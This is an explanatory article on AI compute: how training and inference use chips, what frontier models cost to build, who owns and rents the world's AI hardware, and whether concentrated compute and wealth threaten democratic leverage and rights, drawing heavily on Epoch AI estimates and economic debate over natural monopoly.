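# AI compute, concentrated wealth and democratic power

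## What are compute, frontier AI and democratic power?

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it comes from specialised chips, thousands of which work together in large data centres. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Building a frontier model takes more compute than a university or small company can usually afford.

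Economists, political scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether this weakens democracy. Some expect the few organisations that control the compute to gain too much influence. Others worry more about what happens to citizens once governments and employers need fewer of them. A third group expects competition, regulation and elections to keep power spread out.

### Training, inference and the hardware

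Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training is the one-off computation that produces a model. A program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on its training data. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do work, so the compute it needs grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and training on one side and inference on the other, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware and spending behind AI. Much of the research and training half never goes into a model that the public hears about. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the run that produces a named model as only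 the last step, after many experiments at smaller and larger scales.

Analysts measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion of them. The AI processor in a 2024 iPad Pro performs about 38 trillion a second, and at that speed it would need some 400,000 years to do the same work, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates. (It would also run out of memory.)

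Developers cut the time to a practical length by splitting the arithmetic across a very large number of AI chips, which are processors specialised for doing many simple operations at once. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the release price of Nvidia's H100, the flagship of 2022, as $34,000. Frontier projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. One company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan.

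The data centre supplies these chips with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will need enough power for a city the size of Seattle. Anyone with satellite pictures can find such a site by its cooling equipment, so a company cannot easily hide a large stock of compute from the host country's government.

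Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A developer with one million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at once. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

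H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic, but the speed of inference also depends on memory and on how quickly chips pass data to each other. In the November 2026 summaries on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured by 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A company's share of the world's H100-equivalents is therefore only a rough guide to its share of the work that AI can do.

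### Owning, renting, using and deciding

People who say that a company "controls" compute may mean that it owns the chips, rents them, uses a model running on them, or decides who else may use them. Companies often do some of these things but not others.

Ownership is the easiest to estimate, though it is not always clear-cut, since some data centres belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for loans. A company's AI laboratory also may not have use of all the chips its parent owns. Google owns more AI compute than any other firm, but about half of it goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, and Google DeepMind has to share the rest with products such as Search.

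OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies: OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The renter chooses what the chips compute for as long as the contract lasts. The owner may well be a competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its own models, with the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips.

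Most people and firms neither own nor rent AI chips. They send a request through an app or an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and a model on somebody else's machine returns the answer. A single request can involve several companies. Microsoft, for instance, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own cloud, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue without operational control of the chips. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, but they still need access to chips.

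The remaining form of power is the power to refuse access. A developer can keep its best model to itself, and a cloud company can turn a customer away. A government can restrict access without owning any chips or models. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the rules several times. Smuggling weakens these controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

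The power to refuse people access to compute or AI models matters more for democracy than owning the chips. A firm can shut people out of a model they rely on even if it owns few chips, while long contracts may oblige a firm with millions of chips to serve whoever has paid.

### Rights and leverage

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Democracy gives some of that ability to everybody. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, the political scientist Boix (2021) describes democracy as a procedure in which citizens vote on how to govern themselves, and which lasts only while the losers would rather accept defeat than bear the burden of imposing an alternative.

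Democratic power in this sense has two parts, formal rights and leverage. The formal rights include the vote, access to independent courts and free speech. Leverage is the ability to make others bargain by withholding something they need, such as work, taxes or military service. A law can grant or abolish the rights, but leverage depends on others needing what is withheld.

The division resembles the one in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) between *de jure* power, which institutions such as elections allocate, and *de facto* power, which groups have because of their wealth, weapons or ability to organise. *De facto* power is the wider idea because it also covers elites. Strikers have some, and so do landowners who bribe politicians. An AI company's money and compute would give it *de facto* power too.

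People can have leverage without wealth or rank. In *Can Power from Below Change the World?* (2008), the sociologist Frances Fox Piven points out that people with no assets mine the coal and look after the babies, and that those who depend on this work are vulnerable if the workers withhold it. Piven also shows that rights and leverage reinforce each other. Officials are slower to send troops against a strike when they fear voters who sympathize with the strikers. In the United States, the mass strikes of the 1930s won unions a legal framework, and the unions' influence in elections later helped protect part of it.

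Most of the time this power goes unused. To use it, people have to recognise that others depend on them, organise, often break rules, and then endure the loss of whatever they have interrupted, including their own wages. A decade with few strikes is therefore not enough to show whether workers have kept or lost their leverage.

### From expensive chips to political power

The claim that unequal access to compute endangers democracy is really a chain of claims:

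1. Frontier AI costs so much that only a few organisations can build it.
2. A small number of people therefore control the compute.
3. Everyone else gets worse access to AI, or access that somebody can revoke.
4. Those in control turn their position into political advantage, or ordinary people lose leverage because the powerful no longer need them.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains the economics of the first step in the chain. Chips, memory, electricity, engineers and repeated experiments are largely fixed costs, which favour firms that can finance big projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. These firms' advantage then grows as better models attract customers, whose money pays for the next round of infrastructure.

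Unequal access to AI matters more if people come to need it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that they might, and compares AI with the smartphone, which has slowly become necessary for taking part in society. If AI goes the same way, a handful of companies will control who can take part. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) makes a similar forecast about politics, that people will need access to frontier models to participate effectively.

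To illustrate political advantage, Stead and Hobbs imagine an actor whose infrastructure has become indispensable to governments and industries, and who uses that position to dictate terms and resist regulation. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, describes the limiting case of people losing leverage. If machines did all the economic and military work, people would have no valuable labour to withhold, and strikes would be less effective.

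Each of these links can fail independently. Costs might stop excluding rivals if progress shifts from expensive training towards inference, a possibility that 80,000 Hours raises. High costs need not concentrate all the compute among a few developers, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced ones probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Competition between sellers could keep giving the public better models. Even where control is concentrated and access is poor, courts, regulators and voters may still do their jobs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentration to explain both how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

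The links in the chain also depend on each other less than the numbering suggests. Suppose AI did most paid work, a thousand competing firms owned the chips, and everyone had the best model on their phone. A strike would still cost employers very little. Workers can therefore lose leverage without the first three links, and a policy that spreads compute more widely might do nothing to prevent it. Wide access to AI doesn't guarantee widely shared gains, either. Stead and Hobbs describe a case in which a developer offers its AI to nearly everybody and captures almost all of the economic benefit.

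### Three outcomes under one name

Writers use "power concentration" for outcomes that differ widely in speed and severity. The mildest is more unequal influence within working elections. Officials count the votes honestly and governments can lose office, but the owners of AI get more of what they want through lobbying, donations or their hold on information. Acemoglu and Robinson model a related but more extreme case, "captured democracy", in which democracy survives for a long time while economic rules keep favouring the elite. In their model, an elite with more to lose from majority rule invests more in lobbying, bribery or force, which can cancel part or all of what citizens gain from the vote. One of their cases is the American South after slavery, where landowners' dominance also rested on disenfranchisement and violence, so elections there were not "working" in the ordinary sense.

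Citizens can also lose leverage over the state gradually, without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of administration, security and justice, perhaps with real benefits. Citizens formally remain sovereign and oversight boards still meet, but the boards struggle to control the systems that carry out policy. Because the average person contributes less in tax, the state also risks less by cutting back citizens' power. Checking only whether elections took place would not reveal this loss.

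In a seizure of power, a person or group breaks a government's rules to take control of it, for example through a coup. Dictators today need a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could remove this need. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Whoever took over one government would also still be far from controlling the world. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for a further stage, where a small group has severely disempowered the majority in a self-sustaining order that nobody can meaningfully contest.

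One outcome may make another more likely. 80,000 Hours expects wealth to buy influence, and influence to make a power grab easier. But a country could have very unequal influence for decades without a coup, and each outcome requires different evidence. Records of donations and lobbying are evidence about influence within elections. Assessing the loss of leverage requires knowing how much of a state's revenue comes from ordinary people's work and how many people it needs to police and defend itself. The risk of a seizure of power depends largely on who can give orders to military and government AI systems, and on whether anyone else can countermand them.

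## What does a frontier model cost, and why does the cost leave few developers?

The chain from expensive chips to political power starts with the price of a frontier model. Developers rarely publish it, so outsiders estimate the number of operations in the training run and convert that into money. Epoch AI uses this formula:

> Cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

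Chip speed is the peak number of operations one chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the average fraction of that peak the chip achieves in practice, which is always below one because the chip often has to wait for data. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Everything before the last multiplication therefore gives the number of GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip rented for one hour.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of what Grok 4 needed, would cost about $220 million on Nvidia H800s at $2.35 per GPU-hour. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation it performs about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run would take about 94 million GPU-hours. Finishing in 90 days would require about 43,000 chips running continuously.

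The answer depends heavily on chip utilisation and the price of a GPU-hour, both of which outsiders have to guess. Epoch AI assumes that utilisation in ordinary training is between 15% and 35%, and that a GPU-hour costs between $1.50 and $3.00. Within those ranges, the same run could cost between $120 million and $560 million. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Utilisation is even lower there because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts. At 10% utilisation, the run would cost $660 million.

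### What the price of a run leaves out

Many large companies could afford the $220 million for a final training run, but a developer also pays for the many experiments that come before it, for artificial training data and for models that it never releases.

In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much this adds by comparing the cost of final training runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers.

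| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI matched this spending to the models each company released, allowing a quarter's delay between spending and release. It then used the cost formula to calculate the cost of those models 50,000 times, each time drawing utilisation and prices at random from plausible ranges. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate.

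At OpenAI's ratio, the $220 million run in the example would go with about $2.3 billion of R&D compute. At MiniMax's ratio it would be about $1 billion. (This is only a rough conversion, since the ratios cover all the models a company released in a year.)

Three companies are a small sample, and only OpenAI was at the frontier. The MiniMax figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the final runs' share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware the company owns. Still, the final runs would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax, and about five times the estimate at OpenAI, to make up half of R&D compute.

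Another omission is the cost of buying the chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, studied 41 models from late 2015 to 2023 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Their preferred method counts only electricity and the value the hardware loses during the training run. They assume a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones appear, or roughly $1.25 an hour for a new $34,000 chip. By this method GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, whereas buying the hardware for it would have cost $800 million.

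As a check, they multiplied the chip-hours by cloud rental prices, which gave costs about twice as high as their main estimates on average. For four models, they also estimated the whole development cost, including experiments and staff. Staff, including equity, accounted for 29% to 49% of that cost, and energy for only 2% to 6%. They assumed that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. Epoch AI's later ratios imply spending 4 to 10 times that of the final run, though this spending includes research that never led to a released model.

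Published cost estimates for the same model can therefore differ by a factor of twenty. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of a study by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, puts the cost of training Google's Gemini at $650 million. Cottier and colleagues put Gemini Ultra at $30 million. The chips' loss in value better measures what a model uses up, but their purchase price matters more to a newcomer, unless it can rent tens of thousands of chips at once.

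### The billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If costs kept growing at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

*The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts Epoch AI's public estimates of training costs up to July 2026. The most expensive run on the chart cost about ten times as much as GPT-4, or hundreds of millions of dollars. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have multiplied the cost by about eighteen. Cost growth may have slowed to a doubling each year, or the chart may be missing the biggest runs, since it covers only some models and Epoch AI has had limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

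Insiders have also predicted billion-dollar training runs too early. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about half that in 2024 on the final training runs for all its released models combined.

### Annual bills and borrowed money

A frontier developer has to pay for experiments, the final training run and serving its customers, so its annual compute bill is a better guide to how much money it needs than the cost of any one model. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company's bill had grown from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about three times what OpenAI spent in 2025. Anthropic's bill has grown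 even faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Much of this money goes on inference, which a newcomer with few customers would not need. But infrastructure is also very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front.

Anthropic published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026, before a planned sale of shares. It had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on a $2.0 billion charge for a donation programme and on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts. The company said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026,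 *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

That price difference favours companies that are already large. A cloud provider will reserve capacity for years if it believes the customer will still be able to pay. A start-up with little revenue is a riskier customer, so it is more likely to have to pay the short-term price.

MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with half due by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. OpenAI expects to spend around $750 billion on compute through 2030, up from a projection of about $600 billion earlier in 2026, according to an unnamed person cited in a report that OODA Loop (2026) relays.

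The hyperscalers, the large companies that own most of the data centres, used to pay for construction mainly out of their profits. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of them would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. They are borrowing more to make up the difference. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects their AI-related bond issues to more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. That is around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

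The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system has become more likely to spread to others. The financing is circular when, for example, a cloud company invests in a developer that then spends the money on that company's cloud services. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites press reports that OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion of costs in 2025 to Microsoft, one of its investors.

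Debt could make the industry more or less concentrated. Borrowing lets challengers as well as incumbents build data centres that they could not pay for out of profits. But the payments fall due whether or not revenue grows, and Anthropic warned investors that it cannot promise further growth. A crash could bankrupt some of today's leaders and leave cheap data centres on the market, which companies with plenty of cash, such as Google or Microsoft, would be best placed to buy.

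### How high costs lead to few developers

High costs and several other mechanisms together keep the number of AI developers small. Costs alone would not be enough, since car factories are expensive too and the world has many car companies.

One reason the cost leaves few developers is that most of it does not depend on how many people use the model. A developer that spends $1 billion on a model and has 10 million customers must recover $100 from each, on top of the cost of answering their requests. With 100 million customers, it needs only $10 from each. The developer with more customers can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on its next model.

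Revenue then pays for more compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to over $40 billion in August 2026, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled again in the following quarter. Epoch AI illustrates what could happen if this continues. If two developers together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. The two companies could not keep this up for long, because they would soon be growing as fast as the whole industry's ability to make chips.

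Data may be another barrier. According to a summary of their study in Economic Policy, Korinek and Vipra argue that early developers could collect text from the internet freely, while latecomers can't access much of it. About 79% of major American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. Google, Microsoft and Meta have large private stores of data and depend less on such sites.

Korinek and Vipra also expect developers to merge or ally with companies that supply chips and data, or that sell consumer products. Google already trains Gemini on its own chips and puts it into its own products. It also earns money when a rival does well, since about $121.3 billion of Anthropic's commitments are to Google's cloud. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), warns that such companies can favour their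 own products, sell AI bundled with other services, and make it expensive for customers to leave. All this can happen while the price of using a model falls.

A newer worry is that the best models may help their owners build the next ones. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A developer can use such a model internally for months before selling access to it. If the model greatly speeds up research, a short lead could grow into a long one. So far this is a forecast about one company, and rivals with similar models would get a similar boost.

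### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Railways are the classic case, since a second track between the same two towns is mostly a waste. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that AI is different because the fixed cost of a model is small compared with the market for it, imitators catch up cheaply, user data no longer matters much, and customers want different things from different models.

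They illustrate their argument about fixed costs with rough numbers for OpenAI. A model costs perhaps $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for all its users, and brings in more than $10 billion. One company could therefore serve the market for $6 billion. Two companies that split the customers would spend a total of $7 billion, because each would have to train a model. The duplicated training adds only 17% to the cost, and there is enough revenue for both companies.

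But $1 billion pays only for the final training run, and a company that wants to stay at the frontier must also pay for all the research around it. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference. If R&D in the example costs $5 billion, the same as inference, one company would spend $10 billion and two would spend $15 billion between them, so the waste would be 50%. According to press reports of its accounts, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Goldstein and Salib attribute the losses of frontier developers mainly to investment in research and growth. But much of that investment is a fixed cost for a company that has to keep investing to hold its place.

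Anthropic's accounts give their argument more support. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's revenue covered almost all its expenses, including research, while OpenAI was also growing. The market was evidently large enough for at least two frontier developers.

Goldstein and Salib put more weight on imitation. They cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with compute, so a rival with far less compute can build a model that is only somewhat worse. They argue that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century, the first railway would soon have had competitors.

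There is good evidence that imitators keep up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared hacking skills in October 2026 and found the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. But keeping up costs more than the railway comparison suggests. If costs halve every eight months, a company that waits six months to copy a model still pays about 60% of the original price. Meanwhile, the leaders have moved on to bigger runs. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a leading run grew 2.4-fold a year up to 2023. At that rate, a company that always stays six months behind would pay about 38% of what the leader is currently paying, and one that stays a year behind would pay about 15%. Both companies' bills would still grow 2.4-fold a year, like the leader's.

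The best-known cheap imitation of a frontier model is V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released almost two years after OpenAI's GPT-4. V3 outperformed GPT-4, and its final training run cost just over $5 million, while GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. But DeepSeek had more time, and the $5 million excludes the research that made the run so cheap. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this omission, but reply that OpenAI had such costs too and that others can now reuse DeepSeek's methods.

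Imitators might save more by skipping experiments the leaders had to do, or by distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). If so, final training runs should make up a larger share of their R&D compute. Epoch AI found this at MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of large-scale distillation, but not at Z.ai, so the evidence is inconclusive.

Developers whose models nearly match the best ones also earn much less revenue. China's six leading AI firms, several of which are among the strongest imitators, earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices in China or Western customers' distrust of Chinese suppliers may also contribute to this gap. Even so, its size suggests that a model six months behind the frontier is not a close substitute for the best one.

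Goldstein and Salib have a stronger case on data. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Engineers can build the good problems and simulated environments this requires without any users. This weakens Korinek and Vipra's argument that the AI company with the most users could be protected from competitors because it can train on what they type. But it also makes compute more important, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently.

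### Entry, prices and changing leaders

OECD figures suggest that the market is competitive rather than turning into a monopoly. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period. Eight developers had a model that nobody beat on both quality and price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and they typically kept that position for only a few months.

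These figures describe the whole market for language models. A developer can reach the OECD's frontier with a mediocre model if it is cheap enough, so the rise from two to eight does not mean that eight companies can build the most capable models. The price index measures the cost of a token, the small unit of text that models process. Agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so the cost of a task may rise while the index falls.

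Competition affects the leaders' income. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue still grew by more than $5 billion.

A rich incumbent can lose its lead. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017, with money, computing infrastructure and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. But OpenAI was then spending about $30 million a year on compute, and a newcomer trying to do the same in 2026 would face rivals spending more than a thousand times as much.

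OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in recent years. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI but added that the lead "could be fleeting" because Google was planning to raise $80 billion for AI. This rivalry is good evidence against a monopoly, but all of these companies can raise billions of dollars, so it is weak evidence that anyone else can join them.

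The evidence fits an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, better than a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib count only about four companies at the frontier. They think this may be close to ideal, because temporary profits reward the leaders for innovating and imitators soon compete those profits away. But they focus mainly on prices and quality, and a market can do well on both while a few companies still decide who gets the best models.

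Goldstein and Salib also describe a scenario for 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6% of a much larger world economy. Competition holds their profits to 1% of revenue, so most of the gains go to others, and wealth may become more equal. Goldstein and Salib still call the companies "immensely powerful" despite their low profit margins. They add that someone elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains instead. Their analysis leaves out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look substantially more concentrated than the market for AI models.

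## Who owns and controls the compute?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of these come from TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, so its lead does not depend on how many chips Nvidia will sell it.

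Every other owner was much smaller. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of the total. xAI, which has since become part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, had about 550,000. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

No public register lists who owns which chips. Epoch AI estimates how many chips were sold from the sellers' revenue and chip prices, then divides them among the buyers. It assigns all the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres to the company that designed them, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

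Nvidia's chips make up most of the total and are harder to assign to owners. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not say how much each one buys. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for that breakdown. One of them, the research firm Omdia, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, about twice as many as any other hyperscaler. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for about 13%, and Amazon and Google for about 9% each.

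Epoch AI checks these shares against the companies' capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was rushing to build AI data centres. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised its estimate of Meta's share.

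A further correction is needed because the biggest customers pay less per chip. If hyperscalers buy a share *h* of the chips at a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

> (1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With *h* at about a half and *d* between 5% and 10%, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. A hyperscaler's size therefore gets it only 3% to 6% more compute for the same money.

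The ownership data have several gaps. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip, often to a server assembler, and the chip may not be in use until months later. Epoch AI's count for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI also attributes rented compute to the cloud company that owns it, which is reasonable for measuring ownership but can hide who controls the compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft, for example, rents data centres from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again to its own customers. Microsoft's hold on the market is therefore larger than its own stock of chips suggests.

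The evidence on how hyperscalers' share has changed since the end of 2025 is mixed. Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026. But Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, or about half of Google's total TPU compute at the end of 2025. Some of these may not be Google's, though, because Broadcom also planned to begin selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

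### The companies that use it

Frontier developers use a smaller share of the world's compute than hyperscalers own. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five of these developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
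| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that were probably running at the time. Both totals are uncertain. Adding up the low ends of the ranges gives 27% and the high ends 55%, though the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

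The figure of 16 million depends on how long chips take to start running after they are sold, which Epoch AI assumes is three months. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used 51% of them. Others therefore probably used most of the world's AI compute, but this is far from certain.

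The estimate for OpenAI is the most solid because the company has published how much power its data centres can draw: 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses the power each type of chip needs to convert this into a number of chips. As a check, it made a second estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, and got almost the same result, 1.64 million chips.

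There is no such disclosure for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor might have reasons to misstate this figure, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. The range for Google DeepMind is the widest because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, Search and advertising.

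Some of the remaining compute runs the systems that choose which posts and adverts people see on Instagram and YouTube. Other users include smaller AI developers, companies that run open-weight models, and researchers in biology and robotics. Social media algorithms may well matter for democracy too, but their owners cannot quickly move all of the chips that run them to frontier AI without hurting the advertising business that pays for those chips.

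### Why OpenAI and Anthropic rent

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, mainly because building their own data centres would take so much money up front. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would have cost about $72 billion to build, more than five times its revenue in 2025. Renting let OpenAI spread the cost over the years it used the chips. The hyperscalers could afford to build because they already had very profitable businesses in advertising, software and online retail.

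Renting is also faster, because a cloud company already has land, grid connections and engineers. When Anthropic needed more compute in 2026 than it had ordered, it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its successor, Colossus 2. That is more than twice its total spending on cloud computing in 2025, but Colossus 1 was already running.

A hyperscaler with its own AI laboratory has to decide how many chips to rent out and how many to keep. Google's decision affects both DeepMind and Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main rivals.

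OpenAI and Anthropic may soon own their compute instead of renting it. According to Epoch AI, both are reportedly interested in investing in their own. Klein (2026) goes further in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, writing that the labs "are becoming hyperscalers". If so, the labs will increasingly own the chips as well as decide what to run on them, and the existing hyperscalers will lose some of their power to restrain the labs.

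### Could two developers end up using most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used between 15% and 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, as in Epoch AI's illustration, their share grows by a third each year:

> Share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

It is about 27% after one year and 36% after two. The formula gives more than 100% within six years, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then.

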